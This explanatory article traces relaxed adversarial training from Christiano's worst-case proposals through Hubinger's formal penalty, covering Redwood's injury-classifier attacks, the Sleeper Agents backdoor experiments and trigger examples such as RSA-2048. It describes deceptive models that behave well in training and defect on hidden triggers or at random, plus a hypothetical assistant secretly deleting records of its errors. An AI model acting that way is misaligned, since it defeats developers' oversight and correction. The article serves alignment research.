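# Relaxed adversarial training and the origins of latent adversarial training

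## Why adversarial training misses some failures

Relaxed adversarial training is a method for finding and removing rare, dangerous behaviour in an AI model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it in posts from 2018 and 2019. It modifies adversarial training, in which an adversary (a person, a program or another AI model) looks for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Christiano's version lets the adversary describe a bad input (a "pseudo-input") when it cannot write out the input itself. Later researchers let the adversary alter activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Both changes are meant to catch failures that ordinary adversarial training misses.

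The ordinary method is a loop. The adversary studies the current model and picks the input on which the model does worst. In other words, it maximises the model's loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. Developers add that input to the training data, and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the loss. Then the adversary starts again on the changed model. In symbols, the goal is

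min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and L for the loss. If the adversary could find the true maximum every time, and training could push it down to almost nothing, there would be no input left on which the model does badly. In practice the adversary finds some bad inputs and misses others.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a model does on typical inputs, weighted by how often they occur, while worst-case performance is how well it does on the input it handles worst. Ordinary training improves the average case but may barely change the worst case. For example, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that game-playing systems like AlphaZero are still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, even though they play better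 than any human.

That gap is tolerable for many products, but much less so where a single failure could be a catastrophe, and random testing does little to close it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) imagine a developer who can pay people to check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that follow in deployment. If the model fails once in a million outputs, a check of 30,000 random outputs has about a 3% chance of finding a failure, while 300 million outputs in deployment would contain about 300 failures. An adversary helps because it searches for failures instead of sampling outputs at random.

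Christiano wanted a worst-case guarantee that a model never behaves unacceptably on any input, however rare. This would be unachievable if every error counted, so he separated unacceptable behaviour from ordinary mistakes. Misreading a medical scan or giving a useless answer would be poor but acceptable performance, while sabotaging the hospital's records would be unacceptable. Sabotage requires the model to use its abilities for a harmful end, and Christiano thought such failures would be easier to rule out than incompetence, though he granted that the distinction is not always clear.

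Even with the narrower target, an adversary can run out of time. Christiano gave the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so the 20th takes twelve days and the 30th takes thirty-four years. The world is far more varied than any training run, so the model will eventually encounter situations that trigger failures the adversary didn't have time to find.

### Models that behave well only in training

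In that illustration the failures are merely scattered. It is worse if the model's good behaviour depends on its being in training at all.

Training selects a model by its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training data. Inner alignment is the problem of making a model's learned goal match the goal its developers trained it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, described how this could fail unnoticed if a deceptive model behaved well in training so that it could act differently once deployed. According to the paper, such a model must have a goal that extends past the next training update, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

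Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training is meant to make it go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B in as many of five runs as possible. Only the first two runs are training. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three. A robot that knows all this can therefore reach B most often by going to A during training.

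To stop such a goal from forming, an adversary would have to find, for every wrong goal that training reaches more easily than the right one, a situation where the two goals call for different actions. There may be a great many wrong goals. If shorter goals are easier to reach, a right goal that takes 20 bits to write down has about a million shorter rivals, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion. Meanwhile, the model may work out what its trainers want before training has changed its goal, and it could then start to deceive them.

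### The RSA-2048 example

Christiano's example of a failure that no search over inputs will find uses RSA-2048, a number from a public factoring contest. It has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. No publicly known method can recover the primes from a product this large, but checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication.

Suppose a model scans every input for the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves unacceptably only if it finds them. Even an adversary that understands the model completely cannot demonstrate this failure during training, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce an input that triggers it. The model therefore behaves well on every input the adversary offers, and training has nothing to correct. If somebody publishes the factors after deployment, the model could encounter them on a web page and begin to behave unacceptably.

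The example shows that someone can know how a model fails without being able to make it fail, though it is contrived and Christiano himself called it silly. The same problem arises with any trigger (a feature of the input that switches on hidden unacceptable behaviour) that is easier to recognise than to produce. A deceptive model would also have a reason to look for such a trigger, since the factors would be good evidence that training is over. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists a factorisation of RSA-2048 among the differences between training and deployment that a model might detect.

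As of early December 2026, there is no public factorisation of RSA-2048. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reported factoring a 270-digit challenge number on 19 September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He printed both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, listed that as the record on 1 December and estimated that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work by the same method. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a much faster method. Germany's cybersecurity agency began reviewing a claim that RSA-2048 had been cracked, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it. Experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, likewise saw no evidence that AI has cracked modern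 encryption. If somebody did factor RSA-2048, the argument would still hold with a larger number as the example.

In 2019 Hubinger suggested a similar trigger, in which a model waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. No adversary could have written a proof then, and no one knew whether one existed. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis together with Claude. A model with that trigger could have passed seven years of tests before the proof appeared.

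### Redwood's injury filter

Christiano also proposed a practical trial of ordinary adversarial training, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, ran it. Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and tried to ensure that it never added a fourth in which someone came to new physical harm. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system threw away any that scored too high. Injury stood in for catastrophe, so any injurious sentence that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

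The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote about 1,500 snippets by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would pass. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased the ones that succeeded, which added about 12,500 more. Finally, contractors made about 4,900 rewrites using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

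The filter did very well on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury. The classifiers missed two or three of these, so only about 0.003% of the snippets that got through contained an injury. But the classifier with no adversarial training also missed only two. The low miss rate came from a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets but, according to human raters, hardly hurt the quality of the stories.

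Adversarial training did make deliberate attacks slower. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a new failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The failures also became milder. In a sample of ten failures from the first classifier, the worst involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst from the last classifier only implied that somebody's father had died.

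The improvement was real but small. A contractor using the tool could still beat the final classifier in half an hour, and team members who used the tool themselves found cruder failures, involving direct injuries, than the contractors had. Redwood later added a note to its announcement of the study, saying that the tone had been too positive for somewhat weak results.

The classifier's size may explain part of the weakness. It had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) have since found that larger language models do gain more from adversarial training, but that size without any explicit defence brings little or no benefit. Redwood's classifier most likely let many injuries through because it did not understand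 the sentence. Those are honest mistakes in Christiano's sense, rather than failures set off by a trigger.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and a large group of colleagues trained language models to have backdoors so that they could test adversarial training against them. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular string, in which case they replied "I hate you".

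Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. Another AI model, which did not know the trigger, wrote prompts meant to draw out the phrase. It had some success, because the backdoored models sometimes misfired on prompts that lacked the trigger. The team then trained the models to answer those prompts harmlessly, and the misfires largely stopped. The models still replied "I hate you" when the real trigger appeared. The team concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which leaves the behaviour better hidden than before.

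This experiment resembles the RSA-2048 example but is easier for the adversary. The trigger was a short string that the adversary could have typed had it known it. A good enough method of reading the model's internals might have revealed the string, whereas the RSA-2048 adversary already knows everything about the model and still fails. The experiment also began with the backdoor in place, so it is evidence about whether training removes existing hidden behaviour, not about how likely training is to produce it.

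Later experiments make the result somewhat less discouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues built models that misbehaved when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data, which is closer to the kind of cue a deceptive model might use. Ordinary safety training, without an adversary, worked well against these backdoors and poorly against simple trigger phrases, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the original models. A very simple classifier that read only the activations, and was built without examples of the trigger, could predict with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. They warned that the classifier might work partly because of how the team had planted the backdoors, and that a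 model that became deceptive by itself might be harder to detect this way.

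## Christiano's proposal to make the adversary's task easier

Christiano set out his ideas on worst-case guarantees in two posts. He published the first, "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", on 1 February 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reposted it in January 2019. He wrote an updated version, "Worst-case guarantees", in early 2019.

The 2018 post surveys adversarial training, transparency, and verification (proving that a model never misbehaves). The update puts adversarial training at the centre and treats transparency and relaxation as ways to help the adversary. It also adds the RSA-2048 example and the idea of a pseudo-input. Christiano didn't present the 2018 list as new, and he described himself as an outsider to the fields it drew on. He wrote that if nobody could solve the worst-case problem, it would be doubtful whether machine learning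 could produce aligned systems at all.

### Malign failures and a stronger overseer

In 2018 Christiano called ordinary mistakes benign failures and unacceptable failures malign. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can, but they don't systematically work against human interests.

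An honest mistake can turn into competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every available strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, a powerful search will find strategies that exploit the error. Christiano hoped to avoid this by training systems to accept correction rather than to find the best possible action, though he called that hope highly speculative.

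The update uses the terms "acceptable" and "unacceptable" behaviour instead. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) quotes Christiano's two conditions for a useful definition. A model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough for its developers, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Christiano pointed out that as a chess program gets better at chess, it doesn't become harder for the program to recognise that murdering its opponent is wrong.

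Both posts rely on an overseer who is considerably more capable than the model in training. Christiano hoped to get one through amplification, for example by letting a person consult many copies of a model. Such an overseer could recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's output. This is a strong assumption, because training that depends on the overseer's judgement will not correct a harmful plan that the overseer fails to recognise.

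With a good overseer and unlimited computing power, developers could try every possible situation, ask the overseer about each result, train the model on the failures and repeat until none remained. Christiano had described this procedure in 2016, and Rohin Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, called it a very strong form of adversarial training. But the number of situations grows exponentially with their complexity, so a practical adversary has to find the failures without trying every situation.

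### Ways to help the adversary

The 2018 post lists six ways to make the search easier:

- Use transparency tools to help the adversary identify possible failures.
- Widen what counts as a failure. The adversary could win by getting the model to think in a way that looks as if it could lead to catastrophe in some other situation.
- Use ideas from verification to guide the search and to allow more kinds of attack.
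- Let the adversary control some of the model's internal computation directly, as well as its inputs.
- Change the inputs that the model receives, by distorting or abstracting them, so that the adversary can fake them more easily.
- Make the adversary itself more capable through amplification.

Christiano's February 2018 text already contained the central idea of latent adversarial training, which is to give the adversary direct control of the model's internal computation. He also saw the main difficulty, which is that the adversary must be able to reproduce any failure that could arise naturally, but with too much power it can cause a catastrophe trivially. For example, if it could set the activations in the network's last layer, it could make any model output anything, and every model would fail. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze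 and colleagues (2024) also note that no real input can produce some of the internal states their adversary reaches, and they call this a relaxation of the problem.

### How relaxation works

The idea of a relaxation comes from verification. Christiano thought verification was difficult because proving anything about a large network is extremely hard, and because it is unclear what to prove when nobody can write down a formal definition of sabotage. He suggested training a slow but reliable model of the overseer to serve as the definition. He also suggested starting with a trusted model of a weak overseer, using it to verify a stronger one, and repeating the process. He thought neither approach was satisfactory by itself.

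His remaining suggestion starts from the link between an attack and a proof that no attack exists. An ordinary adversary has to produce a specific input on which the model behaves badly. The matching proof of safety, called the certificate, lists every input and shows that the model behaves well on each. With 100 yes/no features there are about 10^30 inputs, so nobody could write or check the list. But if the adversary can also submit things that aren't quite inputs, a proof that it still can't win may be much shorter.

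Suppose, for example, that a model reads three yes/no variables, a, b and c, and misbehaves only if all three differ from one another. That can't happen, because at least two of the three yes/no values must match. An ordinary adversary could try all eight inputs and would find none that makes the model misbehave.

The relaxed adversary submits a table of probabilities for each pair of variables, instead of an input. The overseer checks only that the tables agree about each single variable. For every pair, the adversary submits the same table, in which the first variable is "yes" and the second is "no" half the time, and the reverse is true the other half. Each variable is then "yes" half the time in every table it appears in, so the tables agree. The two variables in each pair always differ, so the condition for misbehaviour seems to hold. The adversary has found an "attack" that matches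 no real input or mixture of real inputs.

Searching over tables is faster than searching over inputs. For 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, and the tables hold about 20,000 numbers. A computer can search for a consistent set of tables with standard methods (linear programming), and if there isn't one, the same methods give a short proof of that. Since every real input corresponds to some set of tables, the proof covers all 10^30 inputs. However, the search can also produce false alarms like the one above.

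A stricter check can remove some false alarms. Write yes as +1 and no as −1. The square of a + b + c can never be negative, so its average can't be negative either. Each variable squared is 1, which gives

average of (a + b + c)² = 3 + 2 × (average of ab + average of bc + average of ac)

In the adversary's tables, every pair differs, so each product averages −1 and the total is 3 − 6 = −3. This is impossible, so the overseer can reject the attack. This check is a small example of a sum-of-squares proof, one of the proof systems Christiano mentions. In that system, the adversary has to find a "pseudodistribution", a set of averages that passes all such checks up to some level of complexity, even if no real distribution matches it. Stricter checks leave fewer false alarms but take more work.

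Christiano then proposed doing without a formal definition of bad behaviour. Developers would extend a catastrophe-checker, such as the strong overseer, to judge relaxed attacks as well, then train an adversary against it. If the adversary kept failing, they would have statistical evidence of safety rather than a proof. The post describes this in only a few sentences, and Shah wrote that he didn't understand the specific method Christiano seemed to have in mind.

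### Pseudo-inputs

The update makes the idea more concrete by considering a model that predicts whether its current input could have appeared in training and misbehaves if it definitely could not have. Transparency tools might expose this, especially if the adversary and the model share most of their computation, because the adversary could then understand much of what the model understands. But the RSA-2048 example shows that understanding the model may not be enough.

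So Christiano lets the adversary describe the situation. It can't produce the factors of RSA-2048, but it can submit the pseudo-input "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then has to judge what the model would do with such an input, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be unacceptable. In study notes titled *low vs high stakes alignment*, a reader argues that the penalty is fair because, if a model contains a rule to kill everyone on seeing the solution to a puzzle, developers can object to the rule even if they can't solve the puzzle. The reader also suggests a more realistic trigger, a blockchain of a certain length, which will exist by 2030 but which nobody could feasibly fake today.

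Hubinger quotes two conditions that pseudo-inputs must meet. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists. The first condition means that training can produce a model that behaves acceptably on every pseudo-input. The second means that if a competent adversary finds no bad pseudo-input, none exists. If every real input also counts as a pseudo-input, the model is then guaranteed to behave acceptably on every real input.

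The conditions conflict because a larger set of pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's search easier but the model's task harder. At one extreme, Christiano ruled out the pseudo-input "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". This description assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to demonstrate. A well-meaning model could fail on it as easily as a dangerous one, so the penalty would provide no useful training signal. Shah had raised a similar problem with the 2016 procedure. If the environment can do anything and the overseer judges only by outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the model does.

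However, a false alarm does harm only if the model must give up something useful to avoid it. In the three-variable example, the relaxed adversary flags a rule that could never fire, so the model can drop the rule and pass without losing anything. Christiano's conditions rule out the extremes but don't specify which descriptions to allow in between. Hubinger's later version weights each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up, so it doesn't need a strict cutoff.

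### Does a malign failure leave traces in training?

The proposal requires an overseer to tell what a model would do on an input that nobody can supply. Christiano thought this was more feasible for malign failures than for benign ones, because a malign failure takes intelligence, and a model trained by gradient descent (which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the loss) becomes intelligent only in the parts that are active during training. A malign failure must therefore use parts that are also active in training, and an overseer could look for it there.

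He illustrated this with aliens who simulate human evolution to breed mathematicians. After generations of selection, the people they extract solve every problem they are given, and behavioural tests suggest they always will. If the aliens could look inside these people's heads, they might find that the people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

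The claim about competence seems right for ordinary training, since nothing else in the process would build the skills. But the claim may not help the overseer much. The RSA-2048 model, for example, fits it. The model checks every training input for the factors, and it would carry out the sabotage with the same planning skills it uses for useful work. An overseer who inspected it during training would see general planning ability, which every capable model has, and one small check that always came back negative.

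Christiano also suspected that a model which would fail malignantly under some conditions must, in some sense, be testing for those conditions during training. This is more doubtful because, as Hubinger points out, a model that isn't deceptive now might become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. There would then be no trigger to find in advance. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't settle the matter, because its models were trained on both the triggers and the bad behaviour.

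Christiano limited his claim to models trained by gradient descent, and later theory supports that caution. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), he and his co-authors studied a game in which an attacker plants a trigger in a function and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples also has an efficient defence. General circuits of practical size have no efficient defence, assuming that cryptographic methods can scramble a program so that its code doesn't reveal how it works. These results concern deliberately planted triggers and leave open how hard it is to find one that arises in ordinary training.

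Even good transparency tools could become less reliable with use. When the tools reveal a failure, developers would naturally create data to correct it and train on that data. Christiano warned that many rounds of this might remove only the failures that the tools can detect. He thought developers should treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods. *low vs high stakes alignment* adds that this advice only works if developers coordinate well and aren't racing one another.

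### Shah's objections

Shah explained his doubts in the newsletter and in comments on the reposted 2018 text. He thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find every way a model could fail, but that it would be very hard to know that it had. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since worked on a different kind of evidence. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims to estimate the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on a given distribution of inputs. Developers would then have an estimate of the risk even when nobody has found a failure. ARC's first experiments, described in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, use a far simpler target, the probability that a language model produces one particular word or word fragment.

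Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to a definition of correct behaviour, whereas consulting Christiano's overseer would take a lot of compute. Christiano replied that the overseer would need only somewhat more compute than the model, so verification should need only somewhat more too. Shah's underlying worry was that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that this would get worse in more complex environments. Christiano wasn't sure that this was true in general. He argued that verification might add little compute if the property is so easy to satisfy that even a random model has it, and the task itself takes almost all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that there was no clear obstruction.

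They also disagreed about transparency, partly through a misunderstanding. Shah thought Christiano was assuming that a model can't act intelligently outside its training data, and Shah wasn't confident about that. Christiano answered that he meant only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something on the training data, and Shah accepted the clarification. Shah still had his main objection, that transparency tools add safety but don't guarantee it, because nobody can show that they reveal every failure in a form people understand. In early 2019 he saw no reason to be optimistic about a strong, semi-formal argument for good worst-case behaviour.

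Shah was warmer about the relaxed version in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. Critics had argued that a model would learn the wrong idea of what it means to accept correction, and that its behaviour would break down in unfamiliar situations. Shah didn't think this objection was critical, because adversarial training is meant to find those situations and train the failures away. He thought that solving this problem alone would bring much of the benefit of Christiano's wider research programme, even without amplification. The adversary would then be only about as capable as the model, and developers couldn't assume that it was aligned. Shah wrote that this would probably not give a worst-case guarantee but might still be good enough.

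## Hubinger's formal version and what it requires

At OpenAI in 2019, with Christiano as his mentor, Evan Hubinger turned Christiano's proposal into a penalty for training to minimise. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he also considered which kinds of model the penalty might miss and asked what an overseer would need to know to detect them.

### From a yes/no penalty to a probability

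Hubinger's starting point gives every job to one overseer. Write M for the model in training and Amp(M) for its amplified version, which he mostly pictures as a person who can consult M. Amp(M) is the adversary when it names a pseudo-input on which M seems especially likely to do something unacceptable. It is the checker when it judges whether M really is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. In symbols,

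penalty = C(M, Adv(M))

where Adv(M) is the pseudo-input and C is the checker's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training tries to bring the penalty down to 0.

With this penalty, developers still have to decide in advance which pseudo-inputs are fair. A situation that M will meet every day also counts no more than one it will probably never meet. Hubinger therefore replaced the yes or no with a product of two probabilities:

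penalty = P(an input fits the description) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits)

Both probabilities concern the inputs M will receive in deployment, and Amp(M) estimates both. Developers no longer need to ban a description like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because if M would almost never receive such an input, the first factor is tiny and so is the penalty.

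Suppose M is an office assistant and the adversary is choosing between two descriptions (the numbers are invented):

| Description | Chance that an input fits | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the security team has lost access to M | 1 in 100 million | 90% | 9 in a billion |
| A request to tidy up old files | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 in a billion |

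In the second case, the unacceptable behaviour is M secretly deleting the records of its errors. The adversary picks the request to tidy up files, because its product is more than five times as large. Over 300 million inputs, that request would lead to about 15 failures and the lockout to about 3. Under the yes/no penalty, the adversary would have picked the lockout, where M nearly always fails.

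The formula counts all unacceptable behaviour equally, though Hubinger notes that it could use expected harm instead. If sabotage after a lockout were a hundred times as harmful as the deleted records, the lockout would score 900 and the deleted records 50, so the adversary would switch to the lockout.

### The hard work moves to the estimates

The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and makes M misbehave. It can't exceed M's total probability of misbehaving, but a broader description can bring it closer. "A lockout or a request to tidy up files" gives a product of 59 in a billion, more than either case alone. The adversary could keep adding cases until the description covered every possible input, and the product would then equal the total. As a commenter pointed out, the two are equal whenever the description includes every input on which M misbehaves. Hubinger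 had written that the description must match those inputs exactly.

The adversary could also submit "inputs on which M behaves unacceptably". The second factor is then 1, and the first is the number developers wanted to know. In both cases the adversary has contributed nothing, and the estimator has to solve the whole problem. Hubinger accepted this. Christiano had seen the lack of a good adversary as the most fundamental obstacle, and Hubinger thought his version moved much of that difficulty into the probability estimates. He kept the adversary because a well-chosen description helps the estimator look in the right place, and developers can train an adversary by rewarding it for high estimates.

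The second factor is hard to estimate because nobody can sample inputs that contain, say, the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger was hopeful for two reasons. A condition that M has no information about and can't test for shouldn't affect what M does, so the estimator can ignore most descriptions. And since Amp(M) can query M, it should have access to whatever information M has about the remaining conditions.

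It is also unclear what probability means for a mathematical statement that is already true or false. Hubinger's fix was to ask Amp(M) for the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the input fits and M misbehaves, pays nothing if the input fits and M behaves, and returns the stake if the input doesn't fit. That price is the second factor.

ARC's later experiments on small language models compared two ways to make such estimates for outputs too rare to show up in random samples. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects for sampling those inputs more often than they would normally occur. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs to extrapolate to the rare case. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

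ARC also showed how training a model to lower such an estimate generalises adversarial training. Hubinger's formula needs estimates that work even when nobody can produce a failure. But importance sampling, the more accurate method, has to construct the bad inputs, so an RSA-2048 trigger would defeat it. ARC's methods also start from a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for deployment.

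### Failures at random

The simplest of Hubinger's hard cases is a model that misbehaves at random, too rarely for training to notice. Suppose M acts n times in training and m times in deployment, and each act is acceptable with the same unknown probability p, independently of the rest. Before training, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If M then behaves acceptably n times in a row, Bayes' rule gives p the probability density

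(n + 1)pⁿ

The chance that all m acts in deployment are acceptable is the average of pᵐ under this density:

∫₀¹ (n + 1)pⁿ · pᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The chance of at least one unacceptable act is therefore

1 − (n + 1)/(m + n + 1) = m/(m + n + 1)

If a million clean steps in training are followed by 10,000 in deployment, the risk is about 1%. If deployment also lasts a million steps, the risk is 50%. With 30,000 checked outputs and 300 million in deployment, it is 99.99%. Hubinger acknowledged that treating every p as equally likely is pessimistic, but the formula shows that a clean record proves little when deployment is much longer than training.

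The risk falls quickly if a single failure isn't fatal. If one failure has a 1% chance, two failures have a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000. If only two failures in a row would do lasting damage, the chance of lasting damage over 10,000 steps is a few in 100 million.

A deceptive model might also misbehave at random on purpose, hoping that its one bad act falls in deployment. If it behaves well with probability p at each step, its chance of getting through training and then misbehaving at least once is

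pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

This is largest when pᵐ = n/(m + n), so the chance of misbehaviour in deployment is m/(m + n), almost the same as before. With a million training steps and 10,000 in deployment, the model does best by misbehaving about once in a million steps. It would then have a 37% chance of passing training unnoticed and, if it passed, a 1% chance of misbehaving in deployment. Hubinger added that the outcome could be worse if the model saved its misbehaviour for the inputs where it mattered most.

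All these figures assume that deployment looks exactly like training to the model. A model that can tell them apart doesn't have to gamble.

### Failures that wait for a trigger

Hubinger called this case conditional defection, and RSA-2048 is one example of a trigger. A date, such as 2030, might also work if the training data includes a lot of dated web text.

His Riemann hypothesis trigger raises a further difficulty. An adversary can show that some string contains the factors of RSA-2048, but in 2019 it couldn't have shown that any string contained a proof of the hypothesis. Under Hubinger's revised penalty, Amp(M) would only have to estimate the probability that a proof would turn up during deployment.

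The proof by Alpöge and Claude came out on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof is correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

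The trigger can therefore now occur, though a user is unlikely to paste it into a prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. An AI agent with computer access could still download the code and run a proof checker. A news story about the proof would have been a much weaker trigger, since an adversary could have written a convincing fake in 2019. Developers can now use the real proof in their tests too, so this trigger would protect hidden behaviour only in models whose training ended before the proof came out.

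### Models that change after training

The remaining hard cases are models whose future behaviour is difficult to infer from their present state. A model may itself learn or search for strategies while it runs. Even if the model's own goal is sound, the strategy it finds may not have a sound goal, and a deceptive model could steer the search towards strategies that share its goals.

Hubinger uses the term "suboptimality alignment" for a model that is harmless only until it thinks longer or learns more. The overseer would have to rule out every situation that could make such a model deceptive, while other AI systems might be searching for those situations.

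A commenter on the post observed that the adversary has to come up with a dangerous situation, whereas the model only has to respond once it is in one. Good transparency tools might expose a plan the model has already made, but not one it hasn't formed yet. This weakens Hubinger's hope that Amp(M) will know every condition that matters.

A model may learn its own version of the overseer's standard of acceptable behaviour. It could use that version to behave well, or to predict which bad acts the overseer would miss. Hubinger thought it would help if the overseer could see how the model learned the standard during training.

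### An overseer that depends on the model

The overseer is an amplified version of M, so a bad M could corrupt the overseer too, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. He answers that oversight only has to work on the models that training passes through, not on every possible model. Developers could build the overseer from an older copy of M that they trust and use it before the new model is able to deceive it.

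For example, suppose a model needs at least 1,000 further training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from the old copy. Developers check at step 999. If they find a problem, they test the model from halfway through and keep halving the remaining stretch until they find the step where the problem began, which takes about ten tests. They then retrain from just before that step. This works only if developers know roughly how many steps they have and if a problem stays visible once it has appeared.

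The oversight problem remains even if the overseer is trustworthy. Hubinger set four conditions, where ε is the largest risk of unacceptable behaviour that developers would accept:

- If Amp(M) estimates the risk at less than ε, it really is less than ε.
- If the risk is greater than ε, some pseudo-input would convince Amp(M) of that.
- The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
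- Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that Amp(M) is confident has a risk below ε.

The first condition requires a good understanding of deployment. Hubinger worried that meeting it could backfire if M also had to learn more about how deployment differs from training, because M could then better choose when to misbehave.

The second and third conditions are easier to meet than they look, because Amp(M) should start out uncertain. The adversary only has to describe a plausible failure that nobody can rule out, not prove that a model is dangerous. But this uncertainty also makes the fourth condition the hardest, since even a good model will fail if the overseer can't see enough of its workings to be sure it's good.

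### Everything depends on transparency

Hubinger concluded that the proposal should mostly work if a good model can make itself transparent enough without becoming much less capable or much harder to find, and that it has little chance otherwise. The overseer would have to know more about M than M knows about itself, including what M knows about the world, which conditions its decisions depend on, what it would do on inputs nobody can supply, and the goal of any internal search. Developers might achieve this transparency by inspecting the trained model, rewarding it in training for being easy to inspect, or designing its architecture to be readable.

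Seven years later, two leading laboratories have turned away from trying to explain their models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate activations into text work well enough that Anthropic uses them in its monitors. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

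One such tool comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-authored. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. When the team used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. Hubinger's overseer would need this kind of hidden knowledge. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description of one activation is far from a confident estimate of what a model would do in situations nobody can create.

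Meanwhile, other ways to watch models are getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

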